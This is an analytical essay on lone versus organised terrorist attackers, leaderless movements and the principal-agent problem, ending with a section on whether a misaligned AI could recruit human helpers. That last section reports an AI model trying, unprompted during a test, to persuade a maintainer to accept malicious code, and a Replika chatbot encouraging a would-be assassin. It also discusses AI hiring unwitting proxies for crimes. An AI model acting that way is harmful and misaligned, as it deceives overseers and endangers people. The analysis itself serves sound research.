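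Both parts of the formula contribute to this difference. People who radicalised offline were about 2.4 times as likely to complete an attack, and those who completed one killed about seven times as many people each. Multiplying the two gives about 17 times as many deaths for each person who started plotting. The 370 deaths include the very large attacks of 2015 and 2016, so the sevenfold difference would be much smaller in most other years.

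Training abroad seems to have helped only those who had a lot of it. Foreign fighters completed 29 per cent of their attacks, and everyone else completed 28 per cent. Hamid and Ariza give an 80 per cent completion rate for people who had trained for more than a year, but also say that the authorities caught 56 per cent of them. The 80 per cent is apparently another ratio of completed to thwarted cases, and the actual rate is 44 per cent. If the figure for people who had trained for less than a month needs the same correction, 44 per cent is still more than twice their rate.

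Harris-Hogan found much smaller differences in success. Of the 71 plots he studied, al-Qaeda's core directed 10, an affiliated or like-minded group assisted 19, and self-starters planned 42. The three types were almost equally likely to escape detection. One of the 10 directed plots, one of the 19 assisted plots and four of the 42 self-started plots killed at least one victim.

He concluded that no type was clearly more effective, since the three deadliest attacks included one of each. That is fair as a statement about how often plots succeed, but the death tolls were very different. The 11 September attacks killed nearly 3,000 people, the 2005 London bombings killed 52 and the Fort Hood attack killed 13. The four successful self-started attacks killed 17 people in total. Al-Qaeda's other nine directed plots killed nobody, so judging al-Qaeda by those alone would have understated the danger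 it posed.

### Plots nobody knows about

The completion rates for lone actors are almost certainly too high, because researchers can count only the plots that come to someone's attention. A man who plans an attack alone and then loses interest usually leaves no trace, whereas a completed attack is widely reported. A plot abandoned by a group is more likely to be discovered, because any of its members may talk and one may be an informer.

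If another 163 lone plotters, besides the 163 in Hamid and Ariza's database, had made plans and dropped them without anyone noticing, the completion rate would fall from 51 per cent to about 25. Nobody knows how many such people there are. The database probably also omits some plots that the police did notice, because Hamid and Ariza acknowledge that many thwarted plots never become public.

The eight people in Hamid and Ariza's database who radicalised online without any known social contact all completed their attacks, but none of them killed anyone. Their perfect completion rate may reflect how they were categorised. Hamid and Ariza used this category only when the authorities had publicly described someone that way, and officials have more reason to do so after an attack.

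Stings have the opposite effect. They lower the apparent success rate of self-starters by adding foiled plots by people who might never have done anything alone, since many of the people the FBI approaches this way have no real connection to an organisation. *American jihadi terrorism* (Gruenewald, Klein and colleagues, 2016) reports that undercover agents played a part in 42 per cent of the unsuccessful plots in the United States between 1990 and 2014, and informants in more than 64 per cent.

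Gruenewald and colleagues also found several differences between the plotters who failed and the people who killed. Two-thirds of the unsuccessful plots involved bombs, compared with 8 per cent of the fatal attacks, most of which involved guns. These comparisons leave out the Washington sniper murders of 2002, which would otherwise dominate the fatal cases. In 38 per cent of the fatal attacks and 23 per cent of the unsuccessful plots, at least one attacker had travelled abroad to train or fight, though this difference was not statistically significant. Gruenewald and colleagues doubt that the two groups are the same kind of terrorist.

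If they are right, it is a mistake to assume that a foiled plot would have killed as many people as a completed one. A man who had a fanciful plan for a bomb and whose partner was an FBI informant would probably never have killed anybody. Some of the gap between bombs and guns may also come from the choice of method, because a bomb attack is harder to prepare and gives the police more time to notice. An attacker with a gun might have succeeded with no more ability than the bomb plotters who failed.

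Selection can also affect which attacks are linked to an organisation. Investigators spend far more effort on an attack that killed 30 people than on a stabbing that wounded one, so they are more likely to discover contacts behind the first. Since analysts tend to label an attack "inspired" when they find no contact, this would make linked attacks look deadlier than they are. It can't explain the whole gap. Investigators looked very hard at Orlando and Nice and have found no such contact.

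### Why the United States looks different

Older comparisons also suggest that organisations are deadlier in most countries. War on the Rocks cites figures from Ramón Spaaij, who found that lone attackers killed 0.62 people per attack, while terrorist attacks of all kinds killed 1.6. The figures exclude the 2011 attack in Norway, which would have narrowed the gap but not closed it.

In *Deadlier in the U.S.?*, Phillips (2015) compared attacks in 15 developed countries between 1970 and 2010. He found that attacks by organisations were generally far deadlier than attacks by others, but that in the United States lone attackers were generally deadlier. This finding must be about ordinary attacks, because the period includes 11 September 2001, when 19 men from one organisation killed more people than all lone attackers in American history combined.

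Phillips's explanation is that the United States is unusually good at counterterrorism, which makes organised attacks harder. Organisations have advantages that they can use where the state is weak but that become liabilities where it is strong. He therefore expects lone attackers to be deadlier only in countries with especially strong counterterrorism.

Beam and al-Suri would have recognised this argument, and it fits Hamid and Ariza's finding that the authorities stop most groups. But access to guns is another possible explanation. Guns are much easier to buy in the United States than in Western Europe, and a gun raises the number of people one person can kill more than almost anything an organisation could teach him. Hemmingby notes that in most Western European countries a lone attacker without criminal or extremist connections can't easily get an illegal weapon without risking discovery.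 Lone attackers would be deadlier in America under either explanation, so comparing the countries isn't enough to decide between them.

Organisations may also have killed fewer people because they didn't want to kill. According to an LSE blog post, comparisons of lone actors and groups often ignore that most terrorist attacks kill nobody and that some movements deliberately avoid hurting people. American environmental saboteurs are an example. A country with many such groups will have a low average death toll for organised attacks, however capable the groups are. To find out what organisation adds, researchers would have to compare lone attackers and groups that were both trying to kill.

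Recent European experience gives Phillips some support. In *The New Grey Zone*, Neumann (2026) says that lone attackers have carried out most attacks in Europe since the late 2010s, and practically all the major ones in the European Union for several years in the 2020s, partly because security services made it much harder to run an organised network. But he says lone attacks still tend to kill fewer people than group attacks with explosives or several coordinated attackers. Pressure on organisations seems to have changed who attacks in Europe more than how many people a lone attacker can kill.

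### The largest attacks

A few lone attackers have nevertheless killed on the scale of an organised team.

| Attack | Killed | Ties to an organisation |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 11 September 2001 | Nearly 3,000 | Al-Qaeda trained and sent the hijackers |
| Madrid, 2004 | More than 190 | Local cell with help from experienced jihadists |
| Oklahoma City, 1995 | 168 | None known |
| Moscow, 2024 | More than 130 | Islamic State Khorasan Province, though its degree of control is unclear |
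| Paris, November 2015 | 130 | The Islamic State sent the team |
| Nice, 2016 | 86 | None known |
| Norway, 2011 | 77 | None known |
| London, 2005 | 52 | Local cell with help from al-Qaeda |
| Christchurch, 2019 | 51 | None known |
| Orlando, 2016 | 49 | None known |

Below the first row, the two kinds of attack are mixed. Five of these ten attacks had no known organisation behind them. But self-starters have made far more attempts, so we should expect some of them to appear near the top even if each has only a tiny chance of getting there. The list is therefore weak evidence of what any particular self-starter is likely to do, although it shows what one is capable of.

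Rare attacks with very high death tolls make averages unstable. Cato Institute's *Politically Motivated Killers* counts 3,577 people killed by 208 terrorists on American soil between 1975 and 2025. The 19 hijackers of 11 September caused more than 80 per cent of those deaths. The other 189 terrorists killed about 600 people, more than a quarter of them in the Oklahoma City bombing. Whether directed attackers look deadlier than self-starters in America depends mainly on whether the calculation includes 11 September.

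Excluding that morning as a freak event would be wrong, because al-Qaeda had spent years preparing the attack. But one such success in 51 years is too little to tell us how likely another is. Estimates for self-starters have the same problem. A comparison of the two kinds of attack in early June 2016 would have found self-starters much less dangerous than they seemed by the end of July.

The concert-hall attack near Moscow in March 2024 is the best recent evidence for Hoffman's side. Five years after the Islamic State lost its territory, four men connected to one of its branches killed about as many people as the Paris attackers had. Even if a recruiter hired them by message, someone brought the four men together and got them weapons, which self-starters usually can't manage.

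The worst recent attacks in Western countries, in New Orleans and at Bondi, were apparently carried out by self-starters, but each killed only about a tenth as many people as the attack in Moscow.

### How many people try

Self-starters' remaining advantage is that there can be many of them. The number of people a movement kills in a year is the number of plots multiplied by the completion rate and the deaths per completed attack. A movement that can't do much to raise the deaths from each completed attack might try to compensate with more plots. Harris-Hogan says bin Laden did not endorse al-Qaeda's shift towards smaller and more frequent attacks, since bin Laden wanted careful planning and advised against sending anyone on a suicide mission alone.

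Europol counted 24 jihadist attacks in the European Union in 2025. Attackers completed nine of them (37.5 per cent), killing five people, an average of just over half a death per completed attack. Lone men carried out all nine, eight with knives and one with a car.

Judging by the evidence Europol describes, most of the nine had probably never taken an instruction from the Islamic State. One, however, had joined the group in Syria by 2015 and stayed in touch with it after moving to Germany in 2023. In May 2025 he stabbed people outside a bar in Bielefeld, critically injuring four but killing nobody. As with the linked loners in Mullins's data, his connection to an organisation did not make his knife attack especially deadly.

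At five deaths a year, such attackers would take 26 years to kill as many people in the European Union as the Islamic State's team killed in Paris in one evening. Deaths understate the harm, since the same attacks also injured 81 people, 57 of them when an attacker drove a car into a crowd in Munich. A slightly different outcome there could have multiplied the year's death toll. But self-starters would have to attempt vastly more knife attacks to do as much harm as a single trained team can.

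There is no sign of such a rise in the European Union. Member states reported 24 jihadist attacks in 2024 as well, though attackers completed only six. The difference between six and nine is too small to mean much. Arrests for jihadist offences rose from 289 to 347, but most of those arrested were not suspected of preparing an attack, and more policing can itself increase arrests. Broadcast calls reach millions of people, and they and every other influence together produced about two known plots a month across 27 countries.

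A low death toll can suit some attackers. Left-wing and anarchist groups or individuals completed 11 attacks in the European Union in 2025, more than jihadists did, and hurt nobody because they mostly targeted buildings and vehicles. Europol notes that terrorists want to create fear and a wider psychological effect, and that they don't always need many casualties to do so.

Killing more people does not reliably bring a movement closer to its goals. The September 11 attacks, the deadliest directed attack in history, led to al-Qaeda losing its refuge in Afghanistan within months. The Oklahoma City bombing, the deadliest attack by American self-starters, mostly turned people against the bombers' cause.

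## What does a movement lose when volunteers choose the targets?

No leader had a chance to forbid the Oklahoma City bombing, however much it harmed the cause. A movement of volunteers has an extreme form of the principal-agent problem, the difficulty of controlling people who have aims of their own. Employers manage this problem by choosing whom to hire, giving instructions, paying workers, and firing those who don't follow the instructions. A movement that relies on broadcast calls can do almost none of this. It can reward volunteers only with praise, which usually comes after they are dead or in prison.

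### How a campaign can lose while most attacks help

Suppose that 20 self-starters each carry out an attack in a movement's name. Nineteen choose targets that its sympathisers can accept, and each gains the movement one unit of support. The twentieth kills people the sympathisers care about, and the movement loses 40 units of support in the backlash. It ends up 21 units worse off, even though 95 per cent of the attacks helped it.

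If *p* is the share of attacks that backfire, the average attack is worth (1 − *p*) − 40*p*, or 1 − 41*p*. This is negative whenever more than one attack in 41 backfires, in which case attracting more volunteers leaves the movement worse off.

Suppose the movement could examine every plan and veto the bad ones, but the contact this required let the police stop half of the rest. Each plan would then be worth (1 − *p*)/2 on average.

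| Share of attacks that would backfire | Total from 100 volunteers without control | Total from 100 volunteers with control |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | −105 | 47.5 |
| 2% | 18 | 49 |
| 1% | 59 | 49.5 |

With these invented numbers, control does more good than harm for the movement if more than one attack in 81 would backfire. The calculation assumes that an ordinary attack helps the movement at all, which is optimistic. Abrahms (2015), in *Why Groups Use Terrorism*, reports that hardly any group since about 1970 has won its political demands by attacking civilians, and that such attacks tend to strengthen hardliners. Even attacks on soldiers can strengthen hardliners. After two lone attackers each killed a soldier in Canada in October 2014, the country gave its spy agency new powers and public support for fighting the Islamic State grew.

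### Control costs secrecy

The drawback of control in the example comes from a real constraint on clandestine groups. Shapiro (2008), in *Bureaucracy and Control in Terrorist Organizations*, models a leader who knows which target would serve the cause best and an operative who does not. The best target is θ, a point on a line. The leader wants the operative to attack θ, but the operative prefers θ − *d*, where *d* measures their disagreement. The leader can send a message about θ, but this makes the government more likely to find them and the attack more likely to fail. Even if *d* is zero, an operative who hears too little may choose badly. If *d* is large, he also has reason to doubt what the leader tells him.

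Shapiro expects *d* to be large in most groups. People who are good at violence tend to want more of it than is politically useful. Life underground also cuts them off from news of the public's reaction, and they can come to value action for its own sake. In one captured letter, leaders of al-Qaeda in Iraq told a local cell to stop killing people other than spies, soldiers and police, warning that the population would otherwise start fighting them in the streets. They ordered the recipient to come to a meeting two days later.

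Some groups even demand expense reports. Leaders in Jemaah Islamiyah, an Indonesian jihadist group, made members account for their travel costs. Subordinates learn from such paperwork what their leaders care about, but it is also evidence. Shapiro could study al-Qaeda's internal records because American forces had captured them.

Shapiro developed the argument further in *The terrorist's dilemma* (2013). According to Social Science Space's *Book Review* (2015), he treats al-Qaeda before September 2001 as "the exception that proves the rule", because its Afghan refuge gave it a level of security that such groups can no longer expect. Leaderless resistance offers the most secrecy but the least control. Al-Suri hoped that general guidance would make up for some of this lost control, and the Islamic State's virtual planners tried to recover a little of it by messaging attackers, which led to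 many arrests.

### Propaganda of the deed

Anarchists argued about this trade-off a century before Beam did. In July 1881, revolutionaries from Europe and America met in London to revive an international federation that had lapsed four years earlier. *Un punto de inflexión en la historia del anarquismo* (Avilés, 2012) reconstructs the congress from letters and police archives. The delegates failed to rebuild the federation, but they endorsed explosives and "propaganda by the deed", the idea that attacks would spread revolution better than words.

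Before the congress, the Italian Carlo Cafiero had argued for small scattered groups that the police would find hard to detect. The Russian theorist Peter Kropotkin quarrelled with him over it. Kropotkin thought that if the party did nothing but kill policemen and make war on the government, the next revolution would be another massacre of little use to the people. He wanted large workers' organisations alongside the small secret groups, but nobody managed to put this into practice.

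Cafiero had good reason to distrust organisations. A member of the committee that prepared the congress was informing for the Italian government, which paid him a bonus of 150 lire. The French police had founded a Paris anarchist newspaper that promoted the congress, because the prefect thought funding it was the best way to learn what its readers were plotting. A movement without an accepted leadership therefore also risked having its enemies spread some of its messages.

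An anarchist account, *The London Congress of 1881*, disputes that the congress was a defining moment. It quotes Kropotkin asking a court not to confuse his speeches with resolutions about "the diffusion of chemical knowledge".

Between 1894 and 1901 anarchists assassinated the president of France, the prime minister of Spain, the empress of Austria, the king of Italy and the president of the United States. Nobody has shown that an organisation ordered any of these killings. Empress Elisabeth had no political power, and her killer, who had wanted to murder a French prince, chose her because she happened to be in Geneva. American anarchists were so suspicious of Leon Czolgosz that one of their newspapers warned readers he was probably a spy, days before he shot President William McKinley. They could not stop him from killing as an anarchist, even though they could refuse to have him as a comrade.

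Governments punished the whole movement. France restricted anarchist propaganda after a series of bombings, then passed a harsher law the month after its president's murder. It also tried leading anarchist writers alongside a gang of burglars, though the jury acquitted the writers. In 1903 the United States barred foreign anarchists from entering.

Some anarchists came to doubt the value of such attacks. Kropotkin wrote in 1891 that a few kilos of explosives could not destroy a structure built over centuries. Alexander Berkman, who was in prison for trying to kill an American industrialist, thought McKinley's murder had no value as propaganda, while his friend Emma Goldman defended the assassin, Leon Czolgosz. Many anarchists turned to trade unions instead. But Kropotkin had expressed his doubts before any of the five assassinations, and they did not stop the assassins.

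### The Earth Liberation Front

Volunteers for the Earth Liberation Front (ELF) did more of what its publicists wanted. The ELF appeared in Britain in 1992 and in the United States a few years later, as a name that anybody could use for sabotage in defence of nature. Its guidelines, as listed by Garfinkel, required volunteers to cause economic damage to those who profited from destroying the environment, educate the public, and take all necessary precautions against harming any animal, including humans. An FBI official linked the ELF to 600 crimes and $43 million in damage between 1996 and 2002, but its arsonists killed nobody.

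Joosse (2007), in *Leaderless Resistance and Ideological Inclusion*, argues that having no leaders helped the ELF attract people as well as protect them. Members of Earth First!, the older environmental group, had worn themselves out in disputes between those who also wanted to fight for social justice and those who cared only about wilderness. One activist recalled a meeting with 23 proposals on the floor at once. The ELF held no meetings, so people with incompatible politics could commit sabotage under the same name without finding out how much they disagreed.

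Beam assumed that people in a movement think alike. Joosse's argument suggests that they don't have to, provided the movement asks only for a narrow kind of act, whatever the motive. The ELF's rule against harming life probably helped by putting off people who wanted to kill, but nobody could enforce it. In 2002 the people who burned a government forestry laboratory in Pennsylvania announced in the ELF's name that they would no longer hesitate to use guns. Nothing came of the threat, but nobody could have expelled them for making it. Volunteers could also damage the cause while following the rules, as when a 2001 fire at a University of Washington plant centre destroyed endangered plants.

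The ELF's record is also weaker evidence about strangers acting alone than it seems, because members of one cell, known as "the Family", knew one another and planned together. According to the Counter Extremism Project, the cell committed multiple arsons, and a member pleaded guilty as recently as 2022. In 1998, its members burned part of the Vail ski resort in Colorado, causing $12 million in damage. Some of the discipline that outsiders credit to the guidelines may have come from the members' comradeship.

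### Bin Laden's complaints

Osama bin Laden led an organization with known members, ranks and couriers, but he still could not get his followers to choose the targets he wanted. After American forces killed him in May 2011, the U.S. government released 17 of the documents it had taken from his house in Abbottabad, Pakistan. Lahoud, Caudill and colleagues (2012) found in *Letters from Abbottabad* that he was preoccupied with the Muslim civilians whom jihadist groups were killing in attacks at home. He wanted the groups to stop these attacks and concentrate on the United States.

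Bin Laden's objection was partly religious. Islamic law of war sometimes lets a commander attack even though bystanders may die, and he thought regional groups had made this rare exception normal practice. He also feared the political consequences. One of the letters, quoted by the Combating Terrorism Center, warns that if al-Qaeda's Yemeni branch killed tribesmen serving in the army, people would say that al-Qaeda "kills a lot", and the tribes might rise against it.

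In 2010 bin Laden proposed a memorandum that would commit regional leaders to consult al-Qaeda's leadership before acting, and to apologise when they killed bystanders by mistake. If they failed to apologise, his own circle would have to do it for them. He planned to announce "a new phase to correct [the mistakes] we made".

Bin Laden's colleagues disagreed about what to do with groups that used al-Qaeda's name but ignored its advice. Adam Gadahn, an American who advised on propaganda, wanted to disown them. Another colleague wanted to bring them in because they made al-Qaeda bigger. Bin Laden preferred to keep writing to them without granting formal membership, but two of his deputies threatened the Pakistani Taliban with public measures unless the group changed its ways. The Washington Times (2015) cites the analyst Peter Bergen, who thought much of bin Laden's advice never arrived or was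 ignored.

Seventeen documents that a government selected are thin evidence for judging a whole organisation, and Lahoud and colleagues cannot tell whether all of bin Laden's letters were delivered. The affiliates also had their own commanders and local wars, so they were not self-starters. But bin Laden at least knew whom to rebuke, and the problem is worse for a movement of volunteers because its leaders may not know who is planning attacks.

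### Do volunteers choose worse targets than leaders?

Bin Laden's trouble with his affiliates fits Abrahms and Potter's argument in *Explaining Terrorism* that militant groups with weak leadership are more likely to attack civilians. They found that groups in the Middle East and North Africa were more prone to such attacks if they lacked centralised leadership. They also found that groups in the border region of Afghanistan and Pakistan became much less selective in their targets after drone strikes damaged their leadership. Their case study of the al-Aqsa Martyrs Brigade describes a Palestinian group that turned to terrorism when pressure on its leaders left junior members free to act as they wished.

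Abrahms explains that junior members may hope to rise by committing atrocities, have fewer resources and so look for easier targets, and know less about the political risks. The last two reasons apply just as well to a self-starter. He has no ranks to rise through, but he may want standing among people online who admire killers.

The drone evidence is the most useful of the three because it tracks groups as their leadership weakens. But a group whose leaders are being killed may also attack civilians in revenge, which would look much the same in the data. None of the three tests involves strangers who have only heard a group's call to attack.

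Sarah Marsden, writing for CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, describes a study she did with Gilbert Ramsay of how jihadists in the West without ties to militant organisations chose their targets. For a time at least, these attackers typically targeted police officers, soldiers or people they accused of blasphemy, and mostly avoided the mass-casualty attacks that many ideologues urged.

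Lack of skill and weapons explains some of this, but Marsden points out that soldiers are fairly difficult targets and that a person can hurt a crowd by simple means. She and Ramsay distinguish between two justifications for jihad in the propaganda. In the first, jihad is a way to force concessions from enemy states, which favours attacks on civilians and the economy. In the second, it is a permanent religious duty, which favours attacks on the most obvious enemies. Al-Awlaki invited listeners to become like the early Muslim heroes in his stories, and Marsden thinks this appealed to volunteers more than Gadahn's lectures on their obligations. Volunteers who want to be heroes have some reason to prefer soldiers to civilians as targets.

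The study covers attacks from 2001 to 2013. In 2014 al-Adnani told sympathisers that civilians were as legitimate a target as soldiers, and self-starters later attacked crowds in Orlando, Nice, New Orleans and Bondi. The earlier restraint may therefore have depended on doubts about whether attacking civilians was permitted, which the Islamic State helped to remove.

Weak control lets the attackers' preferences replace the leaders', so whether violence becomes less selective depends on how the two differ. Junior members of an armed group may want to kill more civilians than their leaders do, but many of al-Qaeda's admirers were prepared to kill far fewer Western civilians than its leaders wanted. Leaders can also misjudge which target is best for the cause, although Shapiro's model assumes that they know. Bin Laden chose the attacks of 11 September, and al-Qaeda lost its refuge as a result.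 If Abrahms is right that attacks on civilians are especially counterproductive, the volunteers who attacked soldiers may have harmed the cause less than obedient ones would have.

### What a movement gets in return

A movement that does not choose targets can deny responsibility for attacks on them. Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty (SHAC), founded in England in 1999, campaigned to close Huntingdon Life Sciences, a company that tested products on animals. Garfinkel describes a web page that listed eight of the company's senior staff beneath a bull's-eye. SHAC said it neither organised crimes nor knew who committed them, but supported people who chose to break the law. Under this pressure, the company's commercial banks closed its accounts and its insurer dropped it, though the British government then provided both services.

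Leaderlessness probably doesn't explain SHAC's success. Garfinkel thinks somebody must have been coordinating the stolen documents, the websites and the protests. The denials also failed eventually, when an American jury convicted the group's US branch and six activists over the campaign in 2006. Denials are also of limited use against a backlash, since the public may blame the movement whatever its leaders say.

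A leaderless movement also has no leader for the state to kill or capture. *A Theory of Terrorist Leadership and its Consequences for Leadership Targeting* (Freeman, 2014) describes a mixed record for attacks on leaders. Optimists cite groups such as the Red Army Faction in Germany and the Real IRA in Ireland, which collapsed or became less violent after losing their leaders, but there are as many counterexamples. *Leadership decapitation*, a University of Texas thesis, examined 42,000 attacks by 133 groups over 46 years. After groups lost a leader, they carried out more attacks but killed fewer people in each. One would expect this if leaders both restrain their followers and make them more capable. A movement that never had leaders can't be disrupted by losing them, but it also lacks the resources they provide.

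The principal-agent problem matters least to people who want disorder. Some neo-Nazis, including the leaders of Terrorgram, hope that violence will hasten the collapse of society, so they may welcome a backlash. If the 40 units of backlash in the invented example count as a gain instead of a loss, the total rises from −21 to 59. The Islamic State had a similar idea, predicting in its magazine *Dabiq* in 2015 that attacks would make life in the West so hostile for Muslims that they would have to choose between abandoning their faith and joining the caliphate.

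Even these movements may not get what they want from an attack, because the government may grow stronger in response and arrest the propagandists, as Terrorgram's leaders found. But these movements have far less reason than Kropotkin or bin Laden had to worry about who the victims are.

### Who can call it off?

An organisation can end its campaign, though not always at once. The Provisional IRA ordered its members to stop in 2005, and the Basque group ETA dissolved in 2018. In July 1997 jailed leaders of Egypt's Islamic Group announced a ceasefire. That November gunmen linked to the group killed 62 people at Luxor, but the group's violence largely stopped after that. These leaders had members who recognised their authority and a government that could respond.

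A propagandist who changes his mind can only publish another message. Copies of the first appeal stay in circulation, and a volunteer who prefers it can decide that the author has weakened or sold out. In 1998 Iran's government promised Britain that it would not threaten Salman Rushdie's life or encourage anyone else to do so, but this did not stop Hadi Matar from attacking him in 2022.

No truly leaderless campaign seems to have ended because somebody called it off. SHAC announced the end of its campaign in 2014, but it had organisers who could make that decision. The ELF faded after arrests without any announcement. When a movement doesn't have to obey its leaders, they can renounce a method without ending its use. In 1990 some of Earth First!'s best-known activists in California gave up driving spikes into trees, which can injure sawmill workers. Seven years later somebody spiked trees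 at a logging site in Oregon and claimed it for the ELF.

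## What does this record suggest about people who act for an AI?

Anarchists, Klansmen and jihadists wrote appeals, and people who shared their aims answered them. Some AI researchers now worry that a misaligned AI, one pursuing aims its developers did not intend, could also gain human helpers. It might hire, threaten or persuade them. Those it persuaded would be volunteers, and the record of earlier volunteers is some guide to how useful they would be.

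*AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) defines persuasion as changing people's minds by giving them reasons they can inspect and reject, unlike manipulation, which deceives them. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026) is about messages that mislead or manipulate the people who are supposed to control AI systems. In July 2026, during a test of its hacking ability, an AI model tried without being prompted to persuade the maintainer of a real software project to accept malicious code. The attempt failed. The history of terrorism is a poor guide to how often such attempts will work, because the maintainer would only have had to approve a change, but it is a better guide to whether an AI could get strangers to commit violence.

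Krook (2026) argues in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* that an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with little supervision, could pay people through online labour platforms to unknowingly do parts of a crime. They would resemble the unwitting proxies that Europol has warned about. Unlike volunteers, who have to want to help, hired people need not share the AI's aim or know that it has one.

### Tool, companion or principal

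In a violent plot, an AI can be a tool for someone already set on violence, a companion that encourages the plotter, or a principal whose aims the plotter serves.

| Role | Where the aim comes from | Closest human precedent | Public evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | The attacker | A magazine that printed instructions | At least eleven plots in Europe and North America since early 2025 |
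| Companion | The attacker, though the conversation may strengthen it | A virtual planner who offered encouragement | One case in which a judge found that it contributed, and several lawsuits |
| Principal | The AI | An organisation that directs or coaches an attacker | No known violent case |

Most of the evidence concerns AI as a tool for attackers. ICCT's *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI*, published in October 2026, counts at least eleven plots involving generative AI and analyses twelve violent plots in which chatbots gave support. It opens with a teenager arrested in Montreal that August on suspicion of planning a school attack. Police allege that the teenager may have used AI to plan it. Because ICCT was looking for practical uses of AI in preparing attacks, its count cannot show how often a chatbot made someone want to attack.

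In Small Wars Journal's own database of plots from 2025, the attackers and plotters used AI to learn about methods and security, to picture the attack they were planning, and to refine their plans in conversation. DW, the German broadcaster, reports that analysts saw a notable rise in such cases that year. Some rise was inevitable because chatbot use was growing across the whole population. A plotter who would have used a search engine in 2020 may well use a chatbot now, and may learn much the same things from it.

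CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* expects AI to make low-level actors modestly more competent, but does not expect a great increase in sophisticated attacks. It points out that untrained people often fail because of stress, inexperience or bad logistics, none of which a chatbot can remove. It also quotes other researchers who think that many claims about AI and terrorism are based more on worst-case speculation than on demonstrated use.

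The best evidence on the other side comes from Nigeria. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) reports that the jihadist group Boko Haram has integrated AI into its combat and daily operations. ICCT describes interviews in which the group's militants said they use chatbots "a lot", including to improve their weapons and tactics. These interviews are good evidence that the militants use chatbots, but weaker evidence of how much the chatbots help them. Boko Haram has commanders, experienced fighters and places to practise, so it can test advice and discard what fails. Someone working alone is much less likely to notice that an answer is wrong.

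Safeguards are also uneven. ICCT cites a test in which Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works with technology companies, put terrorism-related requests to 27 models. About a third gave answers that the testers judged helpful to terrorists.

### The Windsor Castle intruder

On Christmas Day 2021 police arrested a 19-year-old with a crossbow in the grounds of Windsor Castle, where he had come to kill Queen Elizabeth II. That month he had been talking to Sarai, a companion he had created on the chatbot app Replika. According to Krook, he told it on 5 December that he was an assassin, and the reply was "I'm impressed." When he wrote that his purpose was to assassinate the Queen, the chatbot called this "very wise". When he later doubted whether he could do it, the chatbot replied that he could.

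The judge found that this encouragement was part of the reason he went ahead, and in 2023 sentenced him to nine years. But he had the plan before he had the companion. He wanted revenge for the massacre of Indians by British troops at Amritsar in 1919, and earlier in 2021 he had tried to join the armed forces to get near the royal family. He also had a mental illness. Sarai seems to have given him approval at a moment of doubt, which is what the Islamic State's planners most often gave their volunteers. Nobody can say whether he would have gone to Windsor without that approval, but a friend who heard the same plan might have tried to stop him.

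Krook thinks a human who sent those messages would probably have been guilty as an accessory. English law requires very little encouragement. In a 1997 case, the Court of Appeal said that a husband could give enough encouragement by replying "oh goody" to a man who says he intends to kill the husband's wife. But an accessory must also intend to help, and the law does not treat software as having intentions.

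Several American lawsuits make similar allegations. In December 2024 a Texas mother sued Character.AI over chatbot messages to her 17-year-old son that allegedly expressed sympathy for children who kill their parents. A year later the estate of a Connecticut woman sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had strengthened her son's delusions about her before he killed her and himself. In March 2026 a Florida father sued Google, alleging that its Gemini chatbot sent his son on an armed mission near Miami's airport and that the son later killed himself.

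These are plaintiffs' accounts, and plaintiffs naturally quote the most damaging passages from what may be thousands of messages. None of the three complaints describes an attack for a political cause, but they suggest that what happened in the Windsor case was not limited to one early app.

### Has an AI ever been the principal?

The Florida case comes closest, if the father's allegations are true, because the instructions would then have come from the chatbot. But they would be weak evidence that the chatbot had an aim. A chatbot continuing a fantasy with a disturbed user can produce orders, as it can endearments, without any purpose that lasts beyond the conversation.

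Another Florida man seems to have acted for an AI without any instruction. Police shot him dead in April 2025 when he charged at them with a knife. His father told reporters that his son had fallen in love with a character on ChatGPT, come to believe that OpenAI had killed her, and talked of taking revenge on the company's executives. The man had serious mental illnesses. An attack on those executives would have belonged at the inspired end of the scale, although the cause he served was imaginary.

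The Second Circuit's question about Ullah, what happens if the volunteer does nothing, is also useful here. With an ordinary chatbot, usually nothing happens, because the conversation stops when he closes the app. An AI acting as a principal would have to keep track of him and pursue its aim another way if he gave up.

Investigators would struggle to recognise such a case. One message from a planner in Raqqa was enough to prove contact with the Islamic State, but a chat log full of encouragement, like the one from Windsor, could come from a system with a hidden aim or from one that agrees with everybody. To tell them apart, an investigator would want to know whether the same system had pushed many unconnected users towards the same end. For most chatbots, only the provider has the records that would show this.

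### What the persuasion experiments measured

Experiments have shown that AI can be very persuasive under the right conditions. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In one, people chatted for about ten minutes with either an AI or a professional canvasser, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence.

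The AI had a smaller advantage in getting people to give at all. The share who donated was 6 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers, and donors gave about 13 pence more. When the researchers offered the same people another chance to donate about four and a half months later, they could no longer detect an effect from either kind of conversation.

In the experiments on political opinions, the AI also beat champion debaters. Its advantage disappeared when Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human speed and message length, so it apparently persuaded people by giving them more information. More information may not help much in persuading people to commit violence, because the Islamic State's volunteers rarely lacked arguments by the time they found a planner. Many of them wanted permission or the nerve to act.

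Those conversations were open attempts to persuade. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) also tested covert persuasion in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up, the second used a normal chatbot, and the third used a normal chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for the single open conversation.

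This is reassuring about an AI that tries to nudge its users without their noticing, but less so about people willing to hear an open case for violence. Few people are willing, and those few are probably already sympathetic. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla make the general point that a chatbot cannot force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation.

Neither experiment measured willingness to do harm, and no ethics committee would approve one that did. The donors took a moment to give away at most a pound, which the researchers had just offered them, to a cause most people admire. An opinion on economic policy requires no action. An attacker has to overcome his reluctance to hurt people, keep to a plan for weeks or months, and accept prison or death.

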